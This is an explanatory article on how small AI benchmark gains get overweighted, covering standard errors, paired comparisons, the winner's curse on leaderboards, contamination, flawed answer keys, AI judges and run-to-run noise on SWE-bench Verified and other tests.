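# Benchmark hype and the measurement of AI progress: how small gains in test scores come to be given too much weight

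## What a benchmark score is and what it means to give a gain too much weight

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The tasks may be exam questions to answer, photographs to label or bugs to fix in a program. Developers announce new models with tables of benchmark scores, and people outside research use them too. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that AI labs promote models with their coding scores and that companies use the same scores to choose which tools to buy.

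A new model's lead over the old one is often a percentage point or less (a rise from 78% to 79% is one point). Overweighting a gain means drawing a stronger conclusion from it than it supports. Someone can overweight a gain and still be right that AI is advancing fast, because one small gain may not be real even when the field as a whole is moving quickly.

### From answers to a score

SWE-bench Verified, described in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), is a benchmark of 500 coding tasks. Each task starts from a bug report for one of 12 open-source Python projects, which the project's own developers later resolved. The AI system receives the report and the project's code, and edits the files. A grading program then runs two sets of automatic checks that the system never sees. The checks in the first set failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, so they test whether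 the edit fixes the bug. The checks in the second set passed both before and after, so they test whether the edit broke anything else. The system gets credit for a task only if both sets pass.

The score is the share of tasks solved:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i$$

where *n* is the number of tasks and *c* is 1 for a solved task and 0 for a failed one. With 500 tasks, each is worth 0.2 points. GPT-4o, the OpenAI model of the day, scored 33.2%, which is 166 tasks. A gain of 0.8 points, say from 79.0% to 79.8%, is four more tasks, 399 instead of 395.

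The gain of four tasks is a net figure. The newer model may have solved twenty tasks that the older one failed, and failed sixteen that the older one solved. Each solved task adds 0.2 points to the score, however hard it is. Software developers who reviewed the set for OpenAI judged that 196 of the 500 tasks would take an experienced engineer under 15 minutes and that 45 would take more than an hour.

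The quality of the tasks matters as much as their number. OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 tasks from the original, larger SWE-bench, and threw out 68.3% of them for vague descriptions, unfair checks or other defects. In one of the original tasks, a solution could pass only if it produced a warning whose exact wording was not in the bug report. The same GPT-4o model scored 16% on the original set and 33.2% on the screened one.

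The harness, which is the software around a model during a test (its prompts, tools, retries and limits), can move a score even further. OpenAI cites results for the older GPT-4 on a smaller version of the benchmark, where it scored 2.7% with an early harness and 28.3% with a better one. A leaderboard, a public ranking of systems by score, can mix such setups. SWE-bench's main leaderboard ranges from simple loops around a language model to systems that make several attempts and review them, so its maintainers keep a separate view for comparing the models themselves. The research organisation Epoch AI, which calls the benchmark "flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, runs 484 of the 500 tasks in its own harness, which it upgraded substantially in February 2026. Two published scores for "SWE-bench Verified" may therefore come from different tests.

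A benchmark's top score, or state of the art, is the highest result on it so far. Top scores become less informative in two ways. One is contamination, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data. OpenAI warned of this when SWE-bench Verified launched, since the tasks came from public web pages of the kind that developers collect for training. By February 2026, the company was calling the benchmark increasingly contaminated and recommending a different one (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). The other is saturation, when the best systems score so close to the practical maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. On SvelteBench, a small test of code for the web framework Svelte, 31 models share first place with 100%.

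### Three inferences that can fail

Suppose a developer reports a benchmark score of 79.8%, a rival has 79.0%, and a company switches to the first developer because of the difference. The company has made three inferences, any one of which can be wrong even if the other two are right: that the gap reflects a real difference on this test, that the test measures the ability it is named after, and that the extra ability is worth money.

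Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, make a similar division with more steps. They draw on validity theory, the part of psychology concerned with what conclusions a test score can support, and list the conditions each kind of conclusion requires. They also cite the measurement theorist Michael Kane, who compared the steps to the spans of a bridge, where one failed span is enough to close the bridge.

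The 500 tasks stand in for a much larger population of similar tasks, so the gap in scores matters only if the newer model would still lead on fresh ones. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, we can infer that it would if the tasks are independent of the model, are drawn at random from one population, and are numerous enough. Contamination violates independence. With too few tasks, the lead may be due to luck, and statisticians use the standard error to measure how much scores vary by chance.

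A gap of several points can still fail to be statistically significant. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, November 2026) tested seven leading models on 100 coding tasks written by working engineers, with five runs of each model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 67.3%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came second with 63.7%, and the third model scored 46.5%. The 3.6-point gap between the top two was more than four times the gap in the example above, but it was not statistically significant. Pigott reports this in the abstract, which is unusual. In *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, Church and Hestness (2019) complain that leaderboards ought to make clear which differences are significant but rarely include error bars.

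A model can really be better at a benchmark's tasks without being better at coding, reasoning or whatever ability the benchmark is named for. Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first on Pigott's coding benchmark but 71st on SvelteBench, another coding test, with 93.3%. xAI's Grok 4.6 has a perfect score on SvelteBench but is in a group at 32–34% on Pigott's. Saturation explains part of the difference, because near the ceiling a few failed attempts lower a model's rank by dozens of places. But a buyer who saw only one of the two tables would have got the wrong idea of which model to trust with a large, unfamiliar program.

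Scoring rules cause a similar problem. On ImageNet, the best-known benchmark in computer vision, a system makes five guesses about what a photograph shows, and its answer counts as correct if the official label is among them. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the example of a picture labelled "miniature schnauzer". The guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan would earn full marks, while two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign would earn nothing, even if the photograph shows a dog sitting in a street. They also cite work in which experts gave each image several valid labels. The models' ranking stayed largely the same, but the gains of one model over another shrank.

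**From the ability to its value.** The Netflix Prize is the clearest case, because the gain was real and the test measured exactly what the sponsor had asked for. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) describes how Netflix, then a DVD rental service, offered $1 million in 2006 to anyone who could predict customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system did. About 40,000 teams formed. A team led by AT&T researchers reached the target in June 2009 and won the prize, but Netflix never used the solution. It combined 104 algorithms, and Netflix's engineers concluded that the extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort". Netflix had also begun streaming in the meantime and could see what people watched and when they stopped, so predicting their star ratings mattered much less.

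### How benchmarks became the measure of progress

Shared test sets go back to the early 1960s, when several American laboratories were building machines to read handwriting and each evaluated its own. Orr and Kang describe how two researchers at Bell Labs, Highleyman and Kamentsky, had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits, put the 1,800 characters on punch cards, and later offered copies by post. When the two tested other people's methods on the cards, one with a published accuracy of 78.4% scored 19.6%.

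The practice became policy two decades later. John Pierce of Bell Labs had accused the field of living on "glamour" and deceit, and US government support for speech recognition and machine translation had dried up. *Language resources, intelligence, and community* (Liberman, 2018) describes the programmes that restarted in the mid-1980s as a direct answer to Pierce. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) paid for them, and its manager Charles Wayne built them around what became known as the common task, in which everyone worked on the same published problem with the same training data. A neutral government body, today's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), wrote the scoring software and held back the final test data. Participants had to explain their methods to one another when the results came out.

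Many researchers hated being tested twice a year. Liberman quotes the complaint that it was "like being in first grade again". But scoring was automatic and the code was public, so comparisons took almost no effort, and the people who had objected were soon testing themselves every hour. Some groups joined without any funding. Sponsors could see from year to year whether they were getting anything for their money.

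Benchmarks also settled arguments. Church and Hestness recall that reviewers in computational linguistics used to give high grades to papers from their own school of thought and low grades to the rest, and that personalities counted for more than facts. A common score gave the rival schools a result they could all accept. Church and Hestness do not regret the change, but they worry that "mindless metrics" could replace the old quarrels.

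ImageNet then brought the method to a much wider public. From 2010 its organisers ran a yearly contest to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. In 2012 the only entry that used deep learning, a neural network called AlexNet, won with an error rate of 16.4%. That was about ten points better than the runner-up, as *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) recounts, and by 2014 nearly every entry used deep learning. Nobody could have given that gain much more weight than it deserved. The contest had roughly 100 test images per class, so ten points came to about 10,000 photographs, whereas the 0.8-point gain in the example came to four repaired programs.

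### Goodhart's law and the case for small steps

Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) calls benchmarks "the rulers of AI, in both senses of the word". They measure the field and also steer it. Goodhart's law, which comes from a remark Goodhart made about British monetary policy, describes the problem with doing both. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) reproduces his original wording, which concerns statistical regularities that collapse once someone uses them for control. The blog post *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)* sets the original beside the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's shorter, better-known version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." People who are rewarded for a number will find ways to raise it that do little for the thing it stood for. For example,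 a developer who wants four more tasks on SWE-bench Verified can build a better programmer, but it is easier to tune the harness to the benchmark's 12 projects.

It is unclear how much damage this does, but the record is better than the law would suggest. In the essay *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt grants nearly every complaint against benchmarks but points out that ImageNet supported real improvements for almost a decade under fierce competition. Researchers who later checked the results on other image collections found that the scores did not carry over but the ranking of the models mostly did. Hardt is less confident about language models. Developers train them on much of the internet, and nobody outside the developer knows exactly what the training data includes, so a worse model may score higher simply because it "crammed better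 for the test".

There is also a good argument for taking small gains seriously. Liberman, summarising thirty years of common tasks, writes that error rates fall by a fixed percentage each year until they level off, that progress usually comes from many small improvements, and that a 1% improvement is "a reason to break out the champagne". Those improvements were measured by a neutral scorer on test data that nobody had seen, conditions seldom met in a company's launch announcement. But under any conditions, if errors fall by a constant fraction, the gains in points must shrink as scores rise. On a 500-task benchmark, a system that goes from 50.0% to 50.8% has removed four of its 250 failures, while one that goes from 98.0% to 98.8% has removed four of its ten (provided that the last ten tasks can be solved at all).

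ImageNet followed roughly this course. *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a 2026 textbook, lists the winning error rates as 28.2% in 2010, 16.4% in 2012, 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, when the organisers retired the classification contest. A trained human has an error rate of about 5% on the same task. Over the seven years the error rate fell by an average of about 30% a year, in uneven steps. Someone who ignored every gain of less than two points would have seen no progress after 2015, although the error rate fell by more than a third between 2015 and 2017.

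## Statistical analyses of leaderboards: how often a new top score is luck

The late gains on ImageNet were small, but the contest tested models on about 100,000 photographs, so chance contributed little to them. Many benchmarks for language models have 500 tasks or fewer. A model's score on so few tasks depends partly on which tasks the makers included, and a short calculation shows how much.

### The standard error of a score

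Suppose that a model would solve a share *p* of all the tasks that could have gone into a benchmark, and that the makers picked *n* of them at random. Each task is then like the toss of a coin that lands heads with probability *p*. The result of one toss, counted as 1 or 0, has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging *n* independent tosses divides that variance by *n*, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

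$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a score of 79% on 500 tasks, this gives a standard error of √(0.79 × 0.21 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 points. A score lands within 1.96 standard errors of the true value about 95% of the time, so a model that scores 79% might have a true success rate anywhere from 75.4% to 82.6% on such tasks. ImageNet's last winning error rate, 2.25%, had a standard error of less than 0.05 points. Because *n* is under the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

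Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out these formulas for language models and asked developers to print the standard error beneath every score.

The formula gives a perfect score a standard error of zero, however many tasks the model solved, so it is useless for the 31 models that have 100% on SvelteBench. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer and colleagues (2025) advise against the usual confidence intervals on any benchmark with fewer than a few hundred tasks. They found Bayesian intervals much more reliable.

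A more common problem is that tasks come in groups. DROP, a reading test, asks 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage will get several questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error of one model's score went from 0.44 to 1.34 points. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) describes a similar case, where 100 maths questions were ten variants each of ten problems. The formula gave an error of about 3.4 points, while the scores varied by 9.2. SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks from 12 projects, so its true error could also be larger than 1.8 points.

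### Two models on the same tasks

Take the example of a new model with 79.8% and an older one with 79.0%. If each had faced its own random set of 500 tasks, the two errors would combine to √(1.8² + 1.8²), about 2.6 points, and the lead would have to reach 5 points before it counted as significant. ("Significant" here means that two equally good models would produce so large a gap less than 5% of the time.)

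But both models faced the same tasks. If the set happens to be easy, both benefit, and that piece of luck cancels when we subtract one score from the other. Only the tasks on which the models disagree can separate them. Say that there are 50 of these, and that the new model solved 27 and the old one 23. Each disagreement moves the gap by one task up or down, so the gap typically varies by √50, or about seven tasks:

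$$\text{SE}_{\text{gap}} \approx \frac{\sqrt{27+23}}{500} = 0.014$$

The new model leads by 0.8 points, with a standard error of 1.4. The two models disagree on 50 questions, and the new model is right on 27 of them and the other on 23. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about two times in three, as it would in 50 tosses of a fair coin. To be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, the split would have to be at least 33 to 17, a gap of 3.2 points.

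If each model runs through the 500 tasks only once, a gain of four tasks, or 0.8 points, can never be statistically significant on this test. In the best case, the new model solved four tasks that the old one failed and failed none that the old one solved. But if two equally good models disagreed on four tasks, one of them would win all four one time in eight. The smallest lead that can pass is six tasks to none, or 1.2 points.

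*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on most benchmarks, the standard error of the gap between two models is about as large as the standard error of one model's score. For models near 79% on SWE-bench Verified, that is 1.8 points, which corresponds to about 83 disagreements. The 50 disagreements in the example were therefore on the low side, and a typical lead would have to be about 3.6 points, or two standard errors, to be distinguished from luck.

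### Luck in the tasks and luck in the answers

Language models add a kind of noise that older systems mostly lacked, because the same model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Wang therefore separates the noise that comes from the choice of tasks from the noise in the model's answers. The two add up:

$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{\text{variance in task difficulty} + \text{average variance of the answers}}{n}$$

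When a model answers each task once, the standard error from the earlier formula already includes variation from both the choice of tasks and the randomness in the model's answers. Averaging several answers per task reduces only the second. Miller gives an example in which the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks. Compared with one answer per task, two cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. Even unlimited answers would cut it by only two thirds, because the variation from the choice of tasks remains.

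Repeated runs help more when two models face the same tasks, because comparing their scores task by task already removes much of the luck in the choice of tasks. Wang found that most of the remaining noise usually came from randomness in the models' answers. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a lead must be about 11 points to be distinguished from luck without this pairing, and 8 points with it. With pairing and many answers per problem, 2 to 4 points are enough. A developer can therefore often prove a small gain by running the models more times, but few launch announcements give enough detail to show whether this was done.

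Terminal-Bench has fewer than 100 tasks for agents working at a command line. Its developers based their error bars on repeated runs over the same tasks. Wang calls this incorrect because it leaves out the luck involved in which tasks were chosen.

### The winner's curse

Everything so far assumes that we picked the two models before looking at their scores. But the leader of a leaderboard is picked because its score was the highest, and a high score is more likely than a middling one to be partly luck. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions of oil leases, in which the winner tends to be the company that most overestimated the oil's value.

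If ten models would each solve exactly 79% of all possible tasks, their scores on a benchmark of 500 tasks would scatter around 79% with a standard error of 1.8 points. If their errors are independent, the best of the ten scores will on average be 1.54 standard errors, or 2.8 points, too high, which puts the average top score at 81.8%. The winning model's expected score on 500 new tasks is still 79%.

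More contestants make the problem worse and more tasks reduce it:

| Equally able models (true rate 79%) | Average excess of the best score, 500 tasks | The same, 2,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 points | 0.5 points |
| 10 | 2.8 points | 1.4 points |
| 100 | 4.6 points | 2.3 points |
| 1,000 | 5.9 points | 3.0 points |

Real models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so they share some of their luck, and only the luck they don't share can put one ahead of another. If every pair of models has a correlation of *r*, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − *r*). The regularity Wang found implies a correlation of about one half, which reduces the excess for ten models from 2.8 points to 2.0. The excess is smaller still if one model is clearly the best, because that model would have won without any luck.

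Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, use a contest to predict a fair coin. Nobody can do better than 50% in the long run, and the chance that a given entrant gets at least 18 of 20 tosses right is one in 5,000. With 1,000 entrants, the chance that somebody does it is 18%, and the organisers might announce that a coin-flip predictor exists. The entrants need not have cheated or seen the answers. It follows that when a record-holder does worse on new data, the drop alone does not show that its developer trained on the test. Part of it was bound to happen. (A developer who tests many private versions of a model and publishes only the best one creates the same bias inside a single company.)

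### Correcting the top score

The table assumes equal models. On a real leaderboard the models differ by unknown amounts, so the inflation has to come from the data. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated it for 14 benchmarks. Their main case is the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard of 27 February 2026, which had 173 entries, each a model in some harness. For every entry they knew which of the 500 tasks it had solved. Their method imitates the making of a new leaderboard over and over:

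1. Draw 268 tasks at random from the 500, with replacement, so that some tasks come up twice and others not at all. Keep all 173 results for a task together, so that entries which fail the same tasks continue to do so.
2. Rank the entries by their scores on the drawn tasks.
3. Take the winner's score on the drawn tasks and subtract the same entry's score on all 500. The difference is what the luck of the draw added.
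4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or 0.73, because a score on 268 tasks is noisier than a score on 500.

The result is the estimated inflation of first place, and the same procedure gives an estimate for every other place. The usual version of this technique, the bootstrap, would draw 500 tasks each time. It works poorly when models are nearly tied, because it treats the small gaps on the actual leaderboard as real differences in ability. Drawing only 268 tasks adds enough noise to hide those gaps. That number is 500 to the power of 0.9, and Xu and colleagues fixed the exponent in advance but did not derive it from theory.

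Two entries tied for first place at 79.2%, each running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in a different harness. Subtracting the estimated inflation of 0.9 points lowers their score to 78.3%. The top score on this leaderboard rose 13 times during 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

The comparison shows that a typical record beat the previous one by no more than the error in the record itself. This doesn't mean that seven of the thirteen records were luck. Luck had inflated the earlier record in the same way, because it was a winning score too, so much of the inflation cancels when we subtract the old record from the new one. Xu and colleagues did not test the rises one by one, and nobody can say exactly how many of the new leaders were better than the old ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that a developer who claims the top score should lead by more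 than the estimated inflation. This is a lenient standard, since a lead of one point on 500 tasks is still far from significant in a paired test.

The same figures show real progress over the year. If the median of the 13 rises was 0.8 points, at least seven were 0.8 points or more, and the other six were worth at least one task each, so the top score must have climbed by more than six points in 2025. That is several times the estimated inflation.

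The 0.9-point correction is a low estimate. It averages the figures for first and second place because two entries were tied, and the figure for first place alone is 1.12 points. With smaller draws, the estimate for first place rises to as much as 1.91 points. Of the six exponents that Xu and colleagues tried, the chosen one gave the smallest correction on all 14 benchmarks.

The method assumes a fixed set of entries and independent tasks from a single population. The proof behind it also assumes that the entries fall into groups of exactly equal ability with clear gaps between the groups, which is an acknowledged idealisation. Relaxing the independence assumption hardly changed the size of the inflation on SWE-bench Verified. The estimate for first place was 1.20 points when the mix of the 12 projects was kept roughly constant, and 1.16 points when all tasks from a project could rise and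 fall together.

In one of two checks on the results, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark in half at random, found the leader on one half, and looked up its score on the other. They did this 200 times per benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, the leader's score fell by an average of 1.96 points, and the correction predicted all but 0.18 points of that drop. The drop is larger than 0.9 because each half had only 250 tasks. Averaged over the 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the error from 2.38 points to 0.73. It did worst on a LiveBench test with only 50 tasks, where the leader's score fell by 7.8 points and the correction predicted less than 5 of them.

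The other check used 100 simulated leaderboards on which the true ability of every entry was known. On average, the winner's score was 1.41 points too high before the correction and 0.21 points too high after it, compared with 0.46 after the ordinary bootstrap. The typical error on a single leaderboard, counting misses in both directions, fell much less, from 1.97 points to 1.55. The correction reduces the average bias but does not show whether a particular winner was lucky. It can also overcorrect. In a simulation with two models ten points apart, the better one nearly always won and there was almost no bias to correct, but the correction still lowered the winner's score by about 0.18 points.

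The inflation varied a good deal between benchmarks. It ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and was more than one point on seven of the 14:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | After correction | Entries in the leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |
| Tau2, airline customer service | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 |
| Tau2, telecom customer service | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 98.1% | 1 |
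| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7% | 71.2% | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.8% | 77.3% | 3 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 |

The number of tasks explains most of the pattern. The telecom test is the exception, because its leader was well ahead of the others. Even that result is uncertain, because the tasks fall into just three kinds. When Xu and colleagues allowed results on tasks of the same kind to be correlated, the inflation rose from 0.18 to 1.05 points. They also estimated that SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,500 tasks to bring the expected inflation down to half a point, and 63,000 to bring it down to a tenth of a point.

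### Ranks and tiers

The repeated draws also show how stable each entry's rank is. The two leaders on SWE-bench Verified came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third-placed entry came first in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues gave each entry a rank interval, the range of ranks covering the middle 80% of its results. For both leaders, this interval runs from 1st to 6th.

They then grouped the entries into tiers. Starting from the top, they added entries to the first tier as long as all their intervals shared at least one place. The first tier held 13 of the 173 entries, all of which could plausibly be sixth. On 12 of the 14 benchmarks, the first tier had more than one entry.

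The number 13 depends heavily on the chosen settings. The tier has 24 members with 95% intervals and 29 with 99% intervals, but only four when tasks from the same project are drawn together, because fewer entries then have overlapping intervals. Rank intervals from resampling are also open to doubt in general. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) simulated leaderboards with tied models and found that ordinary bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks only 66% of the time. Their own method tests every pair of models and counts how many are significantly better or worse than a given one. Its intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time. Xu and colleagues use smaller draws, which are meant to reduce the trouble with ties, but they describe their intervals as summaries of the draws and do not claim that they cover the true ranks of the whole leaderboard at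 a given rate. Several entries share the lead on SWE-bench Verified, but how many is uncertain.

### Wrong answer keys

Larger benchmarks do not help if the official answers are wrong. The BIRD benchmark tests how well systems translate plain-English questions into SQL, the language of database queries. A system gets credit if its query returns the same result as the official one. Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026), in *SALUS*, checked 200 of the 1,534 public tasks by hand and found that 34% of the official queries were wrong. They then had four language models write queries for every task and built a program that flags suspicious answers from the pattern of disagreement. They estimate that about 37% of the official answers are wrong, with a range of 30% to 43%. The BIRD team had published a corrected version in November 2025, but it still contained 47 of the 68 errors in the hand-checked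 sample.

The top systems on BIRD are one to three points apart. Correcting one wrong answer in the answer key can change the gap between two systems by at most two tasks, which happens when one system loses credit for the task and the other gains it. Zhou and colleagues assumed that all 564 wrong answers have this maximum effect, each in a random direction. The gap would then typically move by 2√564 / 1,534, or 3.1 points, and a lead would have to exceed 5.09 points to be safe. The top system leads none of the next 20 by that much.

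The errors in BIRD's answer key are well documented, but 5.09 points is best read as an upper limit on the damage they do to the ranking, and the true figure is probably much lower. Competing systems often use similar models, so a corrected answer would frequently help or hurt both and leave the gap between them unchanged. The same paper also contains evidence against the estimate. BIRD has a second, hidden set of tasks, and if the public ranking were as noisy as the calculation implies, the rank correlation between the two sets should be about 0.41, but it is 0.66. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the hidden set contains the same kinds of errors, which would reward the same systems twice, but they grant that their model may overstate the noise.

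### AI judges

Some leaderboards have no answer key and instead use a language model to judge which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four such judges grade ten models, and ran each judge ten times on identical answers. Depending on the judge and the benchmark, between two and seven of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were too small to tell which model was better.

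The uncertainty in the ranking came from the limited number of prompts, 500 on one benchmark and 805 on another. Inconsistent judging mattered very little. The main judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave different verdicts on about 5% of comparisons from one run to the next, even with its randomness set to zero, but no judge's top-ranked model changed. When Ayyagari averaged away the judge's inconsistency, the number of unresolved gaps stayed the same in six of seven cases and fell by one in the seventh.

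Switching judges made a bigger difference. Ayyagari listed 15 pairs of models with an expected winner, based for example on public rankings or on which model was newer. Gemini confirmed 12 of them on every run, but only 8 held up with every judge. Standard errors don't show this kind of disagreement, because each judge may be consistent in its own preferences.

### Many comparisons at once

A ranking of nine models contains 36 pairs. If all nine were equally good and we tested each pair at the 5% level, we would expect nearly two false positives. Statisticians correct for this by requiring stronger evidence when they run more tests. In Holm's method, the difference with the smallest p-value must be significant at 0.05/36, the next at 0.05/35, and so on until one fails.

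Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, compared the MMLU scores of nine older models from a table in Meta's Llama 3 report, using Holm's method to correct for multiple comparisons. MMLU has 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Of the eight gaps between models with adjacent scores, the three smallest (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points) were not statistically significant after the correction. The other five, all of 1.5 points or more, were significant.

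Each of the three gaps would have passed if tested alone, and fails only because of the correction. Chandrahas also had to treat the models as if they had answered different questions, because Meta published only total scores, not results for each question. If pairing reduced the error by about 30%, which Wang found to be typical, all three gaps would pass even with the correction. A benchmark with 14,000 questions can probably distinguish models that differ by about a point, which a single run through 500 tasks cannot do.

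### Limits of the calculations

These analyses treat the tasks as random draws from a larger population, but nobody drew them that way. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the populations they name are assumptions and that the published tasks may not be random samples from them.

Whether the choice of tasks counts as error depends on the claim. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) points out that if we only want to know which model does better on these 500 tasks, a repeat of the test would use the same 500, so differences between the tasks are not noise. Wang compares this to a driving test whose questions are published in advance. If the tasks stand in for a wider class of problems, as they do when a developer announces the best coding model, their selection does count as error.

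The standard error understates the uncertainty in the wider claim. It estimates how the score might change with more tasks of the same kind, but not with tasks of other kinds. A company that writes its software in Java, for example, learns little from a very precise score on Python bugs.

The opposite mistake is to treat a gap that is not significant as proof that two models are equal. In the example with 27 wins to 23, the 95% interval for the gap runs from −2.0 to +3.6 points. The new model could be slightly worse than the old one, or better by a larger margin than the one that set most records on the leaderboard. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) avoids this mistake. It compares two ways of prompting seven models and finds that, on one of its datasets, the interval for the difference includes zero in every comparison. It adds that this does not establish that the prompts are equivalent.

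Showing that two models are equal requires a separate test. The analyst decides beforehand what difference would be too small to matter, then has to show that the plausible range for the true difference lies entirely within that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets its limits in advance like this. If two models disagree on one task in ten, the analyst needs nearly 4,000 tasks to narrow the 95% interval for the difference to one point on either side, even when their scores are identical.

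Buyers often have to choose without that much evidence, and even a small lead can help them decide. If the new model has 27 wins to 23 and the buyer has no other information, there is about a 70% chance that it is the better model. That is enough reason to prefer it if both models cost the same and switching is free. The chance is lower if the buyer noticed the new model only because it came top of a list of 173.

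## Repeated runs of the same model: how far the test setup moves the score

The 27 wins and 23 losses in the example came from one run of each model. If the developers had run both models again, some of those results would have changed, even with the same tasks and software. Several groups have measured how much a model's score changes when only the run, the computer or the harness is different.

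### Sixty thousand attempts

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, picking at random among the likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at zero the model always picks the most likely token. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three open models on SWE-bench Verified, each in two harnesses and at two temperatures, one of them zero. Each of the twelve combinations attempted all 500 tasks ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total.

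The best and worst of the ten runs were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart, depending on the combination. In one harness, the model Qwen3-32B scored from 21.4% to 26.4% at its normal temperature, and from 19.8% to 25.2% at zero. Turning off the randomness by setting the temperature to zero cut the average score of another model, DeepSWE-preview, from 31.4% to 20.4% in one harness, and its scores still varied from run to run.

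Six points is the extreme case, since it compares the highest-scoring of ten runs with the lowest. The median standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points, so two runs picked at random would typically differ by about 1.7. The models were also weak by current standards. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) reran a stronger one, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on 445 of the same tasks. It solved about 83% of them, and its score varied by 1.3 to 1.8 points from one run to the next.

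Researchers knew about this variation earlier but had less reason to worry about it. *SWE-agent* (2024), which introduced an early harness for SWE-bench, reported scores from 17.3% to 18.7% across six runs and called the variation relatively low. That description was fair because, at the time, a better harness could raise GPT-4's score tenfold.

### Why randomness remains at temperature zero

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the problem to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, a computer calculates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because rounding the first sum drops the 0.1, but it calculates 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1.

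A server adds numbers in the same order if it gets exactly the same work twice. But it processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how it splits up the sums. The result for one user therefore depends slightly on how busy the server is. This usually doesn't change the text, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one the model outputs, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on that token.

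Thinking Machines sent a large Qwen model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers matched. In a separate speed test, the rewritten version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

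When a model works as an agent, carrying out a task step by step with tools, one changed word can determine whether it succeeds. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs in which Qwen3-32B, at temperature zero, tried to fix a bug in Django, a Python web framework. The first 93 tokens were the same, but then one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, inserted its new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and passed.

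### Memory limits: fewer crashes, then easier tasks

The computer that runs the test also affects the score. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an agent writes programs, installs software and runs checks inside a container, a sealed-off part of a computer with its own share of memory and processing power. The benchmark recommends an amount of each for every task. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) reports that the company's scores did not match the official leaderboard, and that as many as 6% of its tasks were failing because containers crashed. Anthropic's system killed a container the moment it exceeded the recommended amount, while the leaderboard's system allowed short bursts above it.

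Anthropic then ran the same Claude model with the same harness and tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit. The crash rate fell at every step, from 5.8% to 0.5%. The score rose by 6 points in total, which is fewer than six tasks on a benchmark with fewer than 100.

Up to about three times the recommended amounts, the extra resources only made the test more reliable. Crashes fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the change in the score was within the noise, because most of the agents that had crashed were not on the way to a correct solution anyway.

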